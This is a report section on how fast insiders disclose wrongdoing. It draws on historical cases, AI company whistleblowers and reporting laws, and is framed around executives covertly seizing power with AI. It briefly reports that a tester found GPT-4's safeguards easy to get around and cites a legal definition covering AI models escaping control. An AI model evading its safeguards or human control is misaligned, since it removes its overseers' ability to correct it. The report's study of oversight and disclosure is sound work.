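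### The warning that few people believed

In August 2024, more than three months before martial law was declared, an outsider, the opposition lawmaker Kim Min-seok, said publicly that the government might be preparing it. He claimed to have well-founded reasons but did not name an informant, so it is unclear whether an insider had warned him or he had inferred it from public events such as military appointments.

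Most people dismissed his warning as partisan banter, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of the ruling party, accused the opposition of spreading false rumours. "If there is even a shred of evidence, please share it with me," he said (The Korea Times, 2024). One newspaper commentary called the accusations groundless. Han turned out to be on the list of people to arrest.

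It was reasonable to disbelieve Kim Min-seok on the evidence he offered. An opposition politician has an obvious motive to accuse the president of plotting, and South Korea had not been under martial law for more than 40 years. A general who had heard Yoon speak of it would have been much harder to dismiss. People in the army knew of Yoon's remarks while Kim was giving his warning, but as far as the public record shows, none of them told parliament.

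Fear of a leak may also have hastened the plot. On the afternoon of 3 December, the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told people around him that information seemed to be leaking, The Korea Times reported. He then summoned the army chief and contacted three key commanders. A planned task force to seize the election commission's servers was not ready. If the suspected leak made Yoon act sooner, it left less time for further warnings, but it also left the plotters less prepared. An insider deciding whether to report cannot know in advance which effect will matter more.

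### How quickly officials spoke after the declaration

Yoon's television appearance showed everyone what he was doing without the need for a whistleblower, which is the main reason the Assembly could respond within hours. Opposition also came from inside the forces, mostly through slowness rather than disclosure, but slowness can only check a plot that needs soldiers. Choi reports that the court attributed the lack of direct violence by one commander's troops partly to officers and soldiers carrying out their orders passively, and partly to resistance from citizens.

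Prosecutors say Cho Tae-yong, then director of South Korea's spy agency, knew of the martial law plan before the broadcast, according to Asia News Network's *Martial law probe arrests South Korean ex-spy chief Cho, ex-PM Hwang*. They accuse him of failing to report to the Assembly as the law required, even after he heard that troops were moving to arrest party leaders.

His deputy, Hong Jang-won, did not speak out that night, but on 6 December he told the chair of the Assembly's intelligence committee that Yoon had ordered the arrest of prominent lawmakers (The Korea Times, 2024). Hong said he had reported the order to Cho. The agency denied it and said he had told nobody inside during the intervening days, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIS*. *South Korea's Political Turmoil* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) records that by 10 December the commander of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun,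 had also described his orders in public.

Three days is fast compared with any of the data in the earlier sections, and Hong gave his account the day before the Assembly first voted on impeaching Yoon. But martial law had already collapsed by then, and staying silent had become riskier for people who had received illegal orders. Kwak later received nine years in prison, the shortest sentence of the five commanders convicted with him, partly because he had cooperated from the start. The speed of these disclosures doesn't show what either man would have done if the troops had held the Assembly.

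### Insiders' delays and recipients' delays

The table shows how long each insider took to report outside the organization, and how long journalists or officials then took to publish or act. The insider's delay includes any time spent reporting internally.

| Case | Insider's delay | Internal stage | Recipient lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | A few days | None | About 4 weeks | 30 days |
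| Ukraine complaint | At most 18 days from the call | Part of the 18 days | 28 days until Congress knew, 45 until publication | 63 days |
| Tamm | Several weeks or more | Unclear | About 18 months | More than 18 months |
| Shultz, to New York officials | At most 8 months | Unclear | No visible action; about 18 months until the press exposure | 18 to 26 months |
| Cheung, to the federal regulator | More than 17 months | More than 17 months, about 17 of them after she had resigned | About 4 months until the findings | More than 21 months |
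| South Korea, guests at the March dinner | No known external report in the 249 days before martial law | Objections only | None | Too late |
| South Korea, Hong | 3 days from the order | Disputed | Same day | 3 days, after the attempt had failed |

In the cases of Gun, the Ukraine complaint, Tamm and Shultz, the recipient took longer to act than the insider did. The Observer was checking the origin of Gun's document, while the Times, in Tamm's case, gave in to a request from the government it was investigating. Maguire, who received the Ukraine complaint, was a subordinate of the president it accused. Insiders can shorten the checking by handing over evidence that a stranger can verify, but they can do little about a recipient who is under pressure to wait, except tell someone else as well.

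The engineer in the invented case had 34 days left when she first noticed the false record. Gun's memo became public in 30 days, which would have met that limit. The Ukraine complaint took longer than 34 days to become public, although the officer filed it in 18. If every recipient had acted on the day they heard, the Ukraine complaint would also have met the limit, and Tamm's call might have, but Cheung's letter would still have been more than a year late.

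Publication may be a stricter test than necessary, because a regulator or a court could halt a real plot without telling the public. But the regulator in the Theranos case took about two months just to finish its inspection, even though it already had the legal power to enter the laboratory.

### What went with speed

Gun, the Ukraine officer and Hong each reacted to a single email, phone call or order, while Tamm, Shultz, Cheung and the Korean generals were piecing together a pattern. This fits the earlier threshold example, in which one strong piece of evidence had the same effect as several weak ones. But Gun already distrusted the case for war, and the Ukraine officer had been hearing worrying reports for months. A dramatic event may lead to a quick report mainly when the person who learns of it is already suspicious.

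Having a document seems to affect an insider's timing less than one might expect. The Ukraine officer had neither a transcript nor first-hand knowledge but filed within 18 days, while Shultz and Cheung worked with the laboratory's own data and took far longer. Documents did help recipients. The Observer published Gun's memo in four weeks without speaking to her, whereas Tamm's vague call gave Lichtblau only a place to start, and Kim Min-seok's warning without documents persuaded hardly anyone.

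Only Gun faced a visible deadline, since the Security Council was about to decide and the invasion was weeks away. The Ukraine officer was worried about an election more than a year away. A deadline could have helped the Korean generals, but if Yoon chose the date only two days beforehand, they couldn't have known it until it was almost too late. People plotting in secret have good reason to hide their timetable, so the witnesses who most need to report quickly will rarely know of a deadline.

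Knowing whom to tell makes reporting easier for someone who wants to report. It helped the Ukraine officer, who had an inspector general with a legal duty to review the complaint. Tamm had no such person in mind, and tried his supervisors and a Senate staff member before he picked up the phone. Cho, the Korean spy chief, had both a recipient and a legal duty to report, but prosecutors say he told the Assembly nothing.

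Seeking legal advice does not have to delay a disclosure for long. The Ukraine officer was advised to find a lawyer and still filed within 18 days. Gun went ahead without a lawyer and later faced prosecution. In the Theranos case, the company's lawyers probably added to the delay by threatening former employees.

These comparisons are weak evidence of what causes insiders to report quickly. Gun had a single event, a document and a deadline all at once, so we cannot tell from her case which of them made her act fast. The case histories also leave out wrongdoing that no one disclosed, because it has no disclosure date. For each memo that someone leaked within days, there could be ten equally damning ones that no reader reported. If so, a damning memo would look like a cause of fast reporting when it usually leads to no report at all.

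In at least three of the five cases, other insiders also knew of the conduct but did not make the disclosure. About a dozen officials listened to Trump's call, and at least one, Alexander Vindman, took his concerns to White House lawyers, but the formal complaint came from someone who had not been listening. The NSA programme had been running for more than two years when Tamm made his call. "It's stunning that somebody higher up in the chain of command didn't speak up," he told Newsweek. Others in Gun's office received Koza's email the same day she did, with the same war approaching, but she was the one who leaked it.

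## What AI company staff have done and say they would do

None of the insiders in those five cases worked at an AI company, but some staff at AI and technology companies have reported concerns outside their companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, reviewed more than 70 such cases and has published accounts of 22. Six are about people who gave their names, and the other 16 are about anonymous disclosures, mostly to journalists, between March 2025 and February 2026.

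Only one of the six named cases comes from companies that mainly develop AI models. It covers Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, and an open letter he signed with other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other five people worked for large technology firms: Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. Their concerns ranged from a censored search engine to the safety of self-driving features, and none reported a secret plot by a few colleagues.

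AIWI announced that all six had tried internal channels first. But in an overview of the same cases, AIWI says this only of a majority and lists Haugen and Kokotajlo as having reported only externally. Haugen's account in CBS News' *Whistleblower* fits the overview better, since she said she had seen one person after another try to fix Facebook from inside and wear themselves out. If the overview is right, four of the six reported internally first. That is a lower share than in the surveys and court files, but six people are too few for a useful comparison.

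AIWI published the cases to show other insiders what speaking up can achieve and how it can hurt them. It also campaigns for whistleblowers and connects them with lawyers, and it did not ask the companies to check its accounts of the cases. All six cases led to some change at the company, so the collection probably leaves out many insiders whose employers ignored them, as well as witnesses who never spoke up.

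### How long four named insiders took

Jones, a software engineer, reported inside the company first, as is usual. He began testing Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. He found that it could produce violent or sexualised pictures from harmless requests, such as one for a car accident. He told Microsoft in December, and the company referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, he also used Microsoft's system for reporting security incidents, where his case was closed as outside its remit.

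When OpenAI did not reply, Jones posted an open letter to its board on LinkedIn. Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it, and he did. O'Brien's (2024) *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* dates the post to December, while Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* dates it to January. Jones wrote to US senators in January, met Senate staff in February, and wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, on 6 March 2024.

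He therefore spent at most two months raising the problem internally. Part of that time went to finding out which company was responsible, a difficulty that could recur wherever one firm builds a product on another's model. Microsoft and OpenAI both say they investigated immediately and found nothing wrong with their safeguards.

Poulson, a research scientist at Google, was protesting against a project the press had already exposed. On 1 August 2018, journalists revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Poulson learned of it from the news and questioned his managers within days. He circulated a resignation letter inside the company on 20 August and left on 31 August. The Intercept (2018) published an interview with him on 13 September, 43 days after the first story. AIWI's *Jack Poulson* recounts that Google offered at his exit interview to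 overlook his politics "as long as you don't do something unforgivable, like speaking to the press".

The few hundred employees who knew about Dragonfly before August are a better guide to how people respond to a secret project. Poulson wrote in The Intercept (2018) that one of them posted on an internal forum after the leak, saying the project was just as bad as reported. That person had asked to be taken off it, and another employee had left the company over it. Either step let them stop taking part without telling the public. Someone did leak the documents, but it is unclear how long that person had waited.

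Frances Haugen was quick to contact Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, but took months to disclose what she knew. In a conversation with him, transcribed in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), she recalled contacting him on the day in late 2020 when Facebook dissolved her team, which worked on election misinformation. Horwitz had already approached her, so she did not have to look for a reporter.

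The Journal's stories appeared about nine months later, in September 2021. Haugen was still at Facebook for roughly the first five months. She had a new boss to satisfy, and Horwitz sometimes could not reach her. She nearly gave up more than once because she feared someone was reading her messages. Then she learned Facebook did not let staff work from Puerto Rico, where she had moved. She decided to leave and used her last three weeks to gather as much as she could. Horwitz had expected to start publishing within six weeks of her departure in May, but the newspaper took four months.

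AIWI's *Frances Haugen* gives a different order, in which she contacted a lawyer first, perhaps because its account starts with her later decision to release documents.

Kokotajlo's delay is the hardest to measure because there is no obvious date when his concern began. He had worked at OpenAI for two years when he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum, in April 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* attributes his departure to growing concern that OpenAI was putting speed ahead of safety.

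| Insider | Earliest dated sign | First step outside | Time between them | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poulson | Press report, 1 August 2018 | Published interview, 13 September 2018 | 43 days | Letter to senators |
| Haugen | Her team's closure, late 2020 | Contact with a reporter | Same day, after earlier doubts | Press stories about nine months later |
| Jones | First tests, November 2023 | Open letter, December 2023 or January 2024 | Less than three months | Letter to the regulator, 6 March 2024 |
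| Kokotajlo | Unclear | Forum post, April 2024 | Up to two years | Open letter, 4 June 2024 |

Haugen's row shows why measuring the delay only up to first contact can be misleading. If she had been reporting a plot that needed 90 days to carry out, Horwitz would have known her name within those 90 days but would have had none of the documents he later used.

### What OpenAI staff knew before the public did

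Cases of named whistleblowers cover only people who eventually spoke, but three episodes at OpenAI show how long a group of staff can know something before the public does.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, more than 14 months after the meeting, in an article that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the article appeared.

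The episode shows that a whole company's staff can keep a secret from the press for over a year, even though some of them worried that it concerned national security. It should not be read as 14 months of hesitation over reporting wrongdoing. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no information about customers or partners, and many employees may have agreed that there was nothing to report.

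After the breach, Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied firing him over the concerns he had raised. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the company had accused him of leaking to journalists. Even colleagues who did not know which account was true could see that he had warned the board and later lost his job.

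OpenAI's exit agreements stayed out of public view for much longer. The news site Vox, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that the agreements barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. AIWI traces the practice to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

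Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity worth $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed this in a forum comment on 11 May 2024, and Vox published its investigation on 17 May, ending seven years of secrecy. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

This resembles the earlier example in which everyone waits for someone else to speak first. Once one person had accepted the consequences of speaking, journalists and other former employees followed within days. But the signatories had unusually strong reasons to stay silent, because each had promised to in writing and had a lot of money at stake. Some may also have thought the agreement was legal boilerplate.

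The third episode began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and The Next Web (2026) reported that some of them recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and banned the account. Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The internal debate became public only after the attack, when the Wall Street Journal reported it (The Decoder, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*).

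Calling the police about a customer would not have been whistleblowing in the usual sense, but the employees faced a similar choice about whether to go outside the company after their leaders had said no. As far as public reports show, none of them did. According to Fortune (2026), the company had judged that the conversations did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. The employees may have found that reasonable, since many people write about violence and never commit any. Employees whose concerns have been heard may also find it harder to act alone, because someone more senior has considered the same evidence and taken responsibility for the decision.

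### Why 747 people signed one letter and four signed another

OpenAI's staff can act together quickly. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

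The OpenAI employees who signed did not have to discover anything, because the board had announced Altman's dismissal. Signing was also fairly safe, since Microsoft had promised that Sunday to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow Altman, and OpenAI could hardly punish nearly all of its staff. By Monday, not signing may have felt riskier.

Far fewer people, only 13, signed the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of serious risks from AI and asked companies to let employees criticize them and report concerns anonymously. Four were current OpenAI employees, and all four withheld their names. Of the seven signers who gave their names, six had left OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and one, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind.

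The organizers may have approached only a few people, so four signatures do not show that everyone else at OpenAI disagreed. Signing the June letter was also much riskier than signing the November one, which supported a popular chief executive at a time when employees had another job waiting. The June letter criticized their employer, which had only recently promised not to take former employees' equity.

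Rapid collective action by staff helps only if they believe the right people. A board that removed an executive for plotting could therefore face a staff revolt, at least until it could show employees the evidence.

Protests at Google have drawn many signatures, but from a small share of the workforce. More than 1,400 of its 88,000 employees, or about 1.6%, signed a letter about Dragonfly. Poulson believed he was one of about five people who had resigned over Dragonfly, and he was surprised there were so few.

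Google employees campaigned against a military project called Maven in 2018, and in 2026 they protested against an AI contract with the Pentagon. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that layoffs had left technology workers with less influence than they had in 2018. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists since then. The loss of those lists could slow both protests and the discovery of wrongdoing, because employees in different teams have fewer ways to learn that others have noticed the same thing.

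### Anonymous disclosures in 2025 and 2026

Most recent disclosures from AI companies have been anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 such cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classifies 16 of them as concerning AI safety. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI account for most of the 16.

AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common, and notes that one year produced more anonymous cases than the named ones it documented across nearly a decade. That comparison is weak, because AIWI chose its six named cases from a much longer list. It also counts any story about safety that relied on unnamed insiders, whether or not they were disclosing wrongdoing. Sorting the cases by what the sources disclosed gives a smaller number of whistleblowers:

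| Kind of disclosure | Cases | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders alleging serious harm, danger or deception | 5 | Child abuse material on xAI's Grok; ignored warnings about Grok's sexual images; Meta's rules on chatbots and children; shortened safety tests at OpenAI; Meta's benchmark results |
| Conduct that people could reasonably disagree about | 4 | OpenAI's handling of economic research; its search for a leaker; allegations that Altman misled the board; disorder behind changes to Grok's instructions |
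| Mainly company news | 3 | Delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres; the closure of an OpenAI team; departures of xAI's founders |
| Sources wholly or partly outside the company | 4 | xAI's Pentagon contract; US officials' use of Grok to monitor staff; OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits; Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |

Other people might classify a few of the 16 cases differently, but only about a third clearly resemble the kind of report that would matter in a covert seizure of power. News about delayed data centres shows that staff will talk to journalists, but they might not do so about a crime, where the risks would be greater and the evidence harder to get.

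The anonymous cases contain little information about delay, because the date a source first noticed a problem could help identify them. A few details suggest a delay of months rather than days. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers about the risk of child abuse material. The newspaper published their account in February 2026, and the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, so the warnings had probably gone on for some time.

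Many of these stories also relied on several sources. Eight people described OpenAI's safety tests to the Financial Times, and more than 30 xAI workers spoke to Business Insider. Having several sources makes a story more credible, but a reporter who first hears from one frightened employee may need weeks to find the others. If only three people knew about a plot, the reporter would have very few other sources to find.

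It is rarely clear whether anonymous sources first complained internally. A journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that sources generally raise a concern informally more than once, and almost all then try an official channel before approaching the media. This is one reporter's experience across many fields, but Jones followed the same order.

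### What staff say about reporting

Surveys of AI company staff are few, and the available results come from AIWI. Its founder, Karl Koch, described an early round in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode:

- About half of respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether a risk was serious.
- At companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know that it existed.
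- More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers, although one had sent them the survey.
- None were confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

The podcast's published summary gives no sample size, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If 20 people had answered, a result of 55% would be compatible with a true figure of about 34% to 74% among all staff, even if AIWI had chosen them at random. With 100 respondents, the range would be about 45% to 64%. Even if all 20 people had given the same answer, up to about 14% of staff could answer differently.

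AIWI sent survey links through its own network and made a public call for responses, so its sample was not random. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may distrust their employer more than their colleagues do. They may also know more about whistleblowing, in which case awareness among all staff would be even lower than the survey found.

Their comments help explain the numbers. One respondent would not try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency. In *Call on AI Companies*, a post for AIWI's campaign to make companies publish their policies, one insider says that even asking about the procedures feels uncomfortable. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Someone who notices a possible plot might therefore spend the first few days finding out whom to tell, and worry that asking would attract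 attention.

In Koch's interviews, many staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed to believe that their company would fix a glaring problem, or that some regulator would understand it. They worried more about unclear cases. A senior member of one company's safety staff rated the difficulty of judging risks as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior employees often rated it lower. Koch warned that this difference could be due to his small sample.

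The engineer in the invented case, who saw only a false usage record, would be in the unclear position that these employees find hardest.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, was once in a similar position. In late 2022 he was one of about two dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. OpenAI gave the testers a version it expected to refuse harmful requests, but Labenz found its safeguards trivially easy to get around. The staff he dealt with would not answer his questions. He could not tell how worried he should be, so he described the situation to friends who worked on AI safety, and one of them suggested he go to OpenAI's board.

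A board member told Labenz they were confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which suggested to him that the board knew little about the model. OpenAI soon removed him from the project for talking to outsiders. He had also considered going to the press, but feared that publicity would attract more investment and speed up AI development, a worry that few whistleblowers in other industries have about the products they expose.

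AIWI is also running a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI says the survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and uses trivial questions that only an insider could answer to screen out impostors. It covers barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report. The listed topics do not include how long people would wait, so even many responses may not show whether staff would report within days or weeks.

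### Equity, legal threats and secrecy

AI company staff have some reasons for silence that are rare elsewhere, and the largest is probably money. Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and Transformer points out that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. Even if the company threatens no one, an employee who is due to receive shares in two months has a reason to delay reporting until then.

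High pay can also make reporting easier, since people with more financial security report wrongdoing more often. An employee who has already sold shares for several million dollars can afford to lose a job, but someone whose wealth is still tied up in the company, as Kokotajlo's mostly was, has much more to lose.

OpenAI has abandoned the harshest terms. According to Getahun, Altman said that the company had never used the equity clause and that he had not known about it. Vox later published evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the clause and approved it. OpenAI then promised to drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and to release most former employees from theirs. Anthropic also stopped using similar terms. But a clause can deter people even if the company never goes to court over it. Only five former OpenAI employees have said publicly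 that the company released them, so some of the others may still be unsure what they can say.

Confidentiality agreements remain in place at AI companies. Kokotajlo said he was still bound by the one he signed when he joined OpenAI. Laws and company policies exempt some disclosures to the authorities, but an employee may need a lawyer to find out whether a particular disclosure qualifies.

Staff have also seen companies act against people who speak out. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, published a critical book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published whistleblowing policies. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had investigated which employees had access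 to information that had leaked to the press. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, but an employee considering reporting a crime may not expect the company to distinguish that report from a leak of trade secrets.

Secrecy inside AI companies can also make wrongdoing harder to notice and discuss. According to Labenz, a former OpenAI employee said he often could not tell the person at the next desk what he was working on, and was not told what that person was doing. Such rules make it harder for spies to steal a model, but they also reduce the number of people who could notice a plot. An engineer who found a suspicious record might have no colleague she was allowed to discuss it with.

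Speaking out has not ended most of these careers. Jones still works at Microsoft, Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two other signatories of the June 2024 letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Skilled AI researchers are in demand, so losing a job may hurt them less than it would hurt a nurse or an accountant. Krupski, who won two legal cases after reporting safety concerns at Tesla, is still unemployed. He complained about his own employer's conduct, while the letter's signatories mostly criticized how the industry works, which is much safer than accusing a chief executive of a crime.

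## The reporting routes open to AI company staff and the time each takes

An AI company employee who suspects the company's leaders of a plot could tell the compliance office, a state attorney general, a European regulator, the FBI or a journalist. Each route has its own rules about who may use it and what they may report, and some set deadlines for a reply. A compliance office could acknowledge a report within two days but leave an executive's access untouched for months.

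### What the companies have published

OpenAI has the most detailed public policy. Its January version (OpenAI, 2026) lets employees, contractors and interns report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or compliance teams, or an anonymous Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, give an update within 30 days. Anyone who retaliates can lose their job.

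A secret seizure of power would easily count as misconduct, because OpenAI's examples include bypassing access controls and using company resources for personal purposes. But if an employee described the same facts as an "AI safety concern", the compliance team would check whether the right decision makers had enough information, and might pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI does not treat this as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The process could settle a disagreement about a product launch, but it would be little use if the decision makers were the plotters, so an employee who suspected them would do better to report misconduct.

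OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, and it may notify the board's audit committee. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed the new deadlines but found no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders and no right of appeal. AIWI also doubted that employees could enforce the ban on retaliation in court beyond what the law already requires. Directors could act within a week, but only if whoever opened the report passed it on.

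Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out the company's safety commitments. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through a NAVEX system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The policy might cover an executive who secretly copied a model but not one who diverted computing capacity, and Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. A report could reach the officer or the president the same day, but that would not help if both were involved in the wrongdoing.

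Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services. That might be the fastest channel, though Anthropic seems to have designed it with misuse by customers in mind.

Less is known about the other companies. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their policies, and neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind appears to have reported the strictest deadlines: acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. Staff could go to the board or to regulators if the company missed these deadlines.

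xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that its investigators needed management's approval and that it did not accept anonymous reports. Executives could therefore have blocked an inquiry into themselves. By November xAI said that it had changed both rules, but it still had no deadlines. These are the companies' own answers, and outsiders cannot check them against unpublished policies.

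### California's SB 53

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. It gives special protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

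The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from an AI model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that an attack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large it is. Executives who used AI to seize power would probably be directing it themselves, so their plot might not qualify.

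California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who tells a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 created new legal duties, including a requirement that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. These frameworks must address the theft of unreleased models by insiders as well as outsiders. An executive who secretly copied a model would probably breach the framework, and any employee could report that under the general law. Contractors generally could not rely on this protection.

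Retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win. Once they show that their report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But the state's maximum fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation.

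SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers must share the reports with their directors and officers at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. That exception works only if the employee can name everyone involved. If the engineer in the hypothetical case accused one executive, and two directors were secretly helping that executive, both directors could see her report.

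In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that had both trained a large enough model and earned enough revenue to count as a large developer. Others have probably qualified since.

The attorney general could act within a week if a report showed an obvious crime, but SB 53 does not require this. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert, so a lack of expertise may become less of a problem.

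The law's shortest deadlines apply to the companies, which must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Plotters who ran the company could stay silent. Employees could then report the company's failure to disclose the incident, but they might have to wait 15 days to be sure that it had missed the deadline.

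SB 53 may not last in its current form. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had already narrowed who was eligible for protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws.

### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members as well as employees. Employers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also go directly to a public authority.

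The Directive covers breaches of EU law, so someone reporting a plot might have to identify a narrower offence, such as a breach of the EU's AI Act or its data protection rules. National laws can cover more kinds of wrongdoing. Under OpenAI's policy, staff in Ireland can report criminal offences and attempts to conceal them.

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the Act, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025 that gives insiders a direct route to specialists. But it is unclear how quickly the office would read a report, or what it could do within a week about a plot run from California.

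European staff may also be freer to talk to journalists. OpenAI's general policy lists media leaks as misconduct, but its EU appendix states that the law may protect public disclosure if someone reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger or evidence may be destroyed. A covert seizure of power could meet both conditions. An engineer in Dublin might therefore be legally protected if they called a newspaper in the first week, while a colleague in San Francisco might not be.

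### US federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. In June 2026 it was still in its first committee, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter (*S. 1792*). In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still asking Congress to strengthen the bill, and it does not appear to have passed since.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to Congress, a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement or a supervisor. It would cover reports of AI-related breaches of federal law and of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. A covert seizure of power would probably qualify on both grounds.

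The bill would protect people who report dangers that break no law only if the company failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection. A cautious employee might therefore wait for the company's answer before reporting outside it, which would lengthen the internal stage. The bill would give people who suffer retaliation their job back and double back pay, but it would not require anyone to act on their report by a set date.

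Employees can already report crimes to the police or the FBI. Gitau and colleagues note that retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A plot involving hacking or fraud would probably include federal offences. Agents could in principle act the same day, but the engineer would first have to convince them that a false usage record was evidence of a crime.

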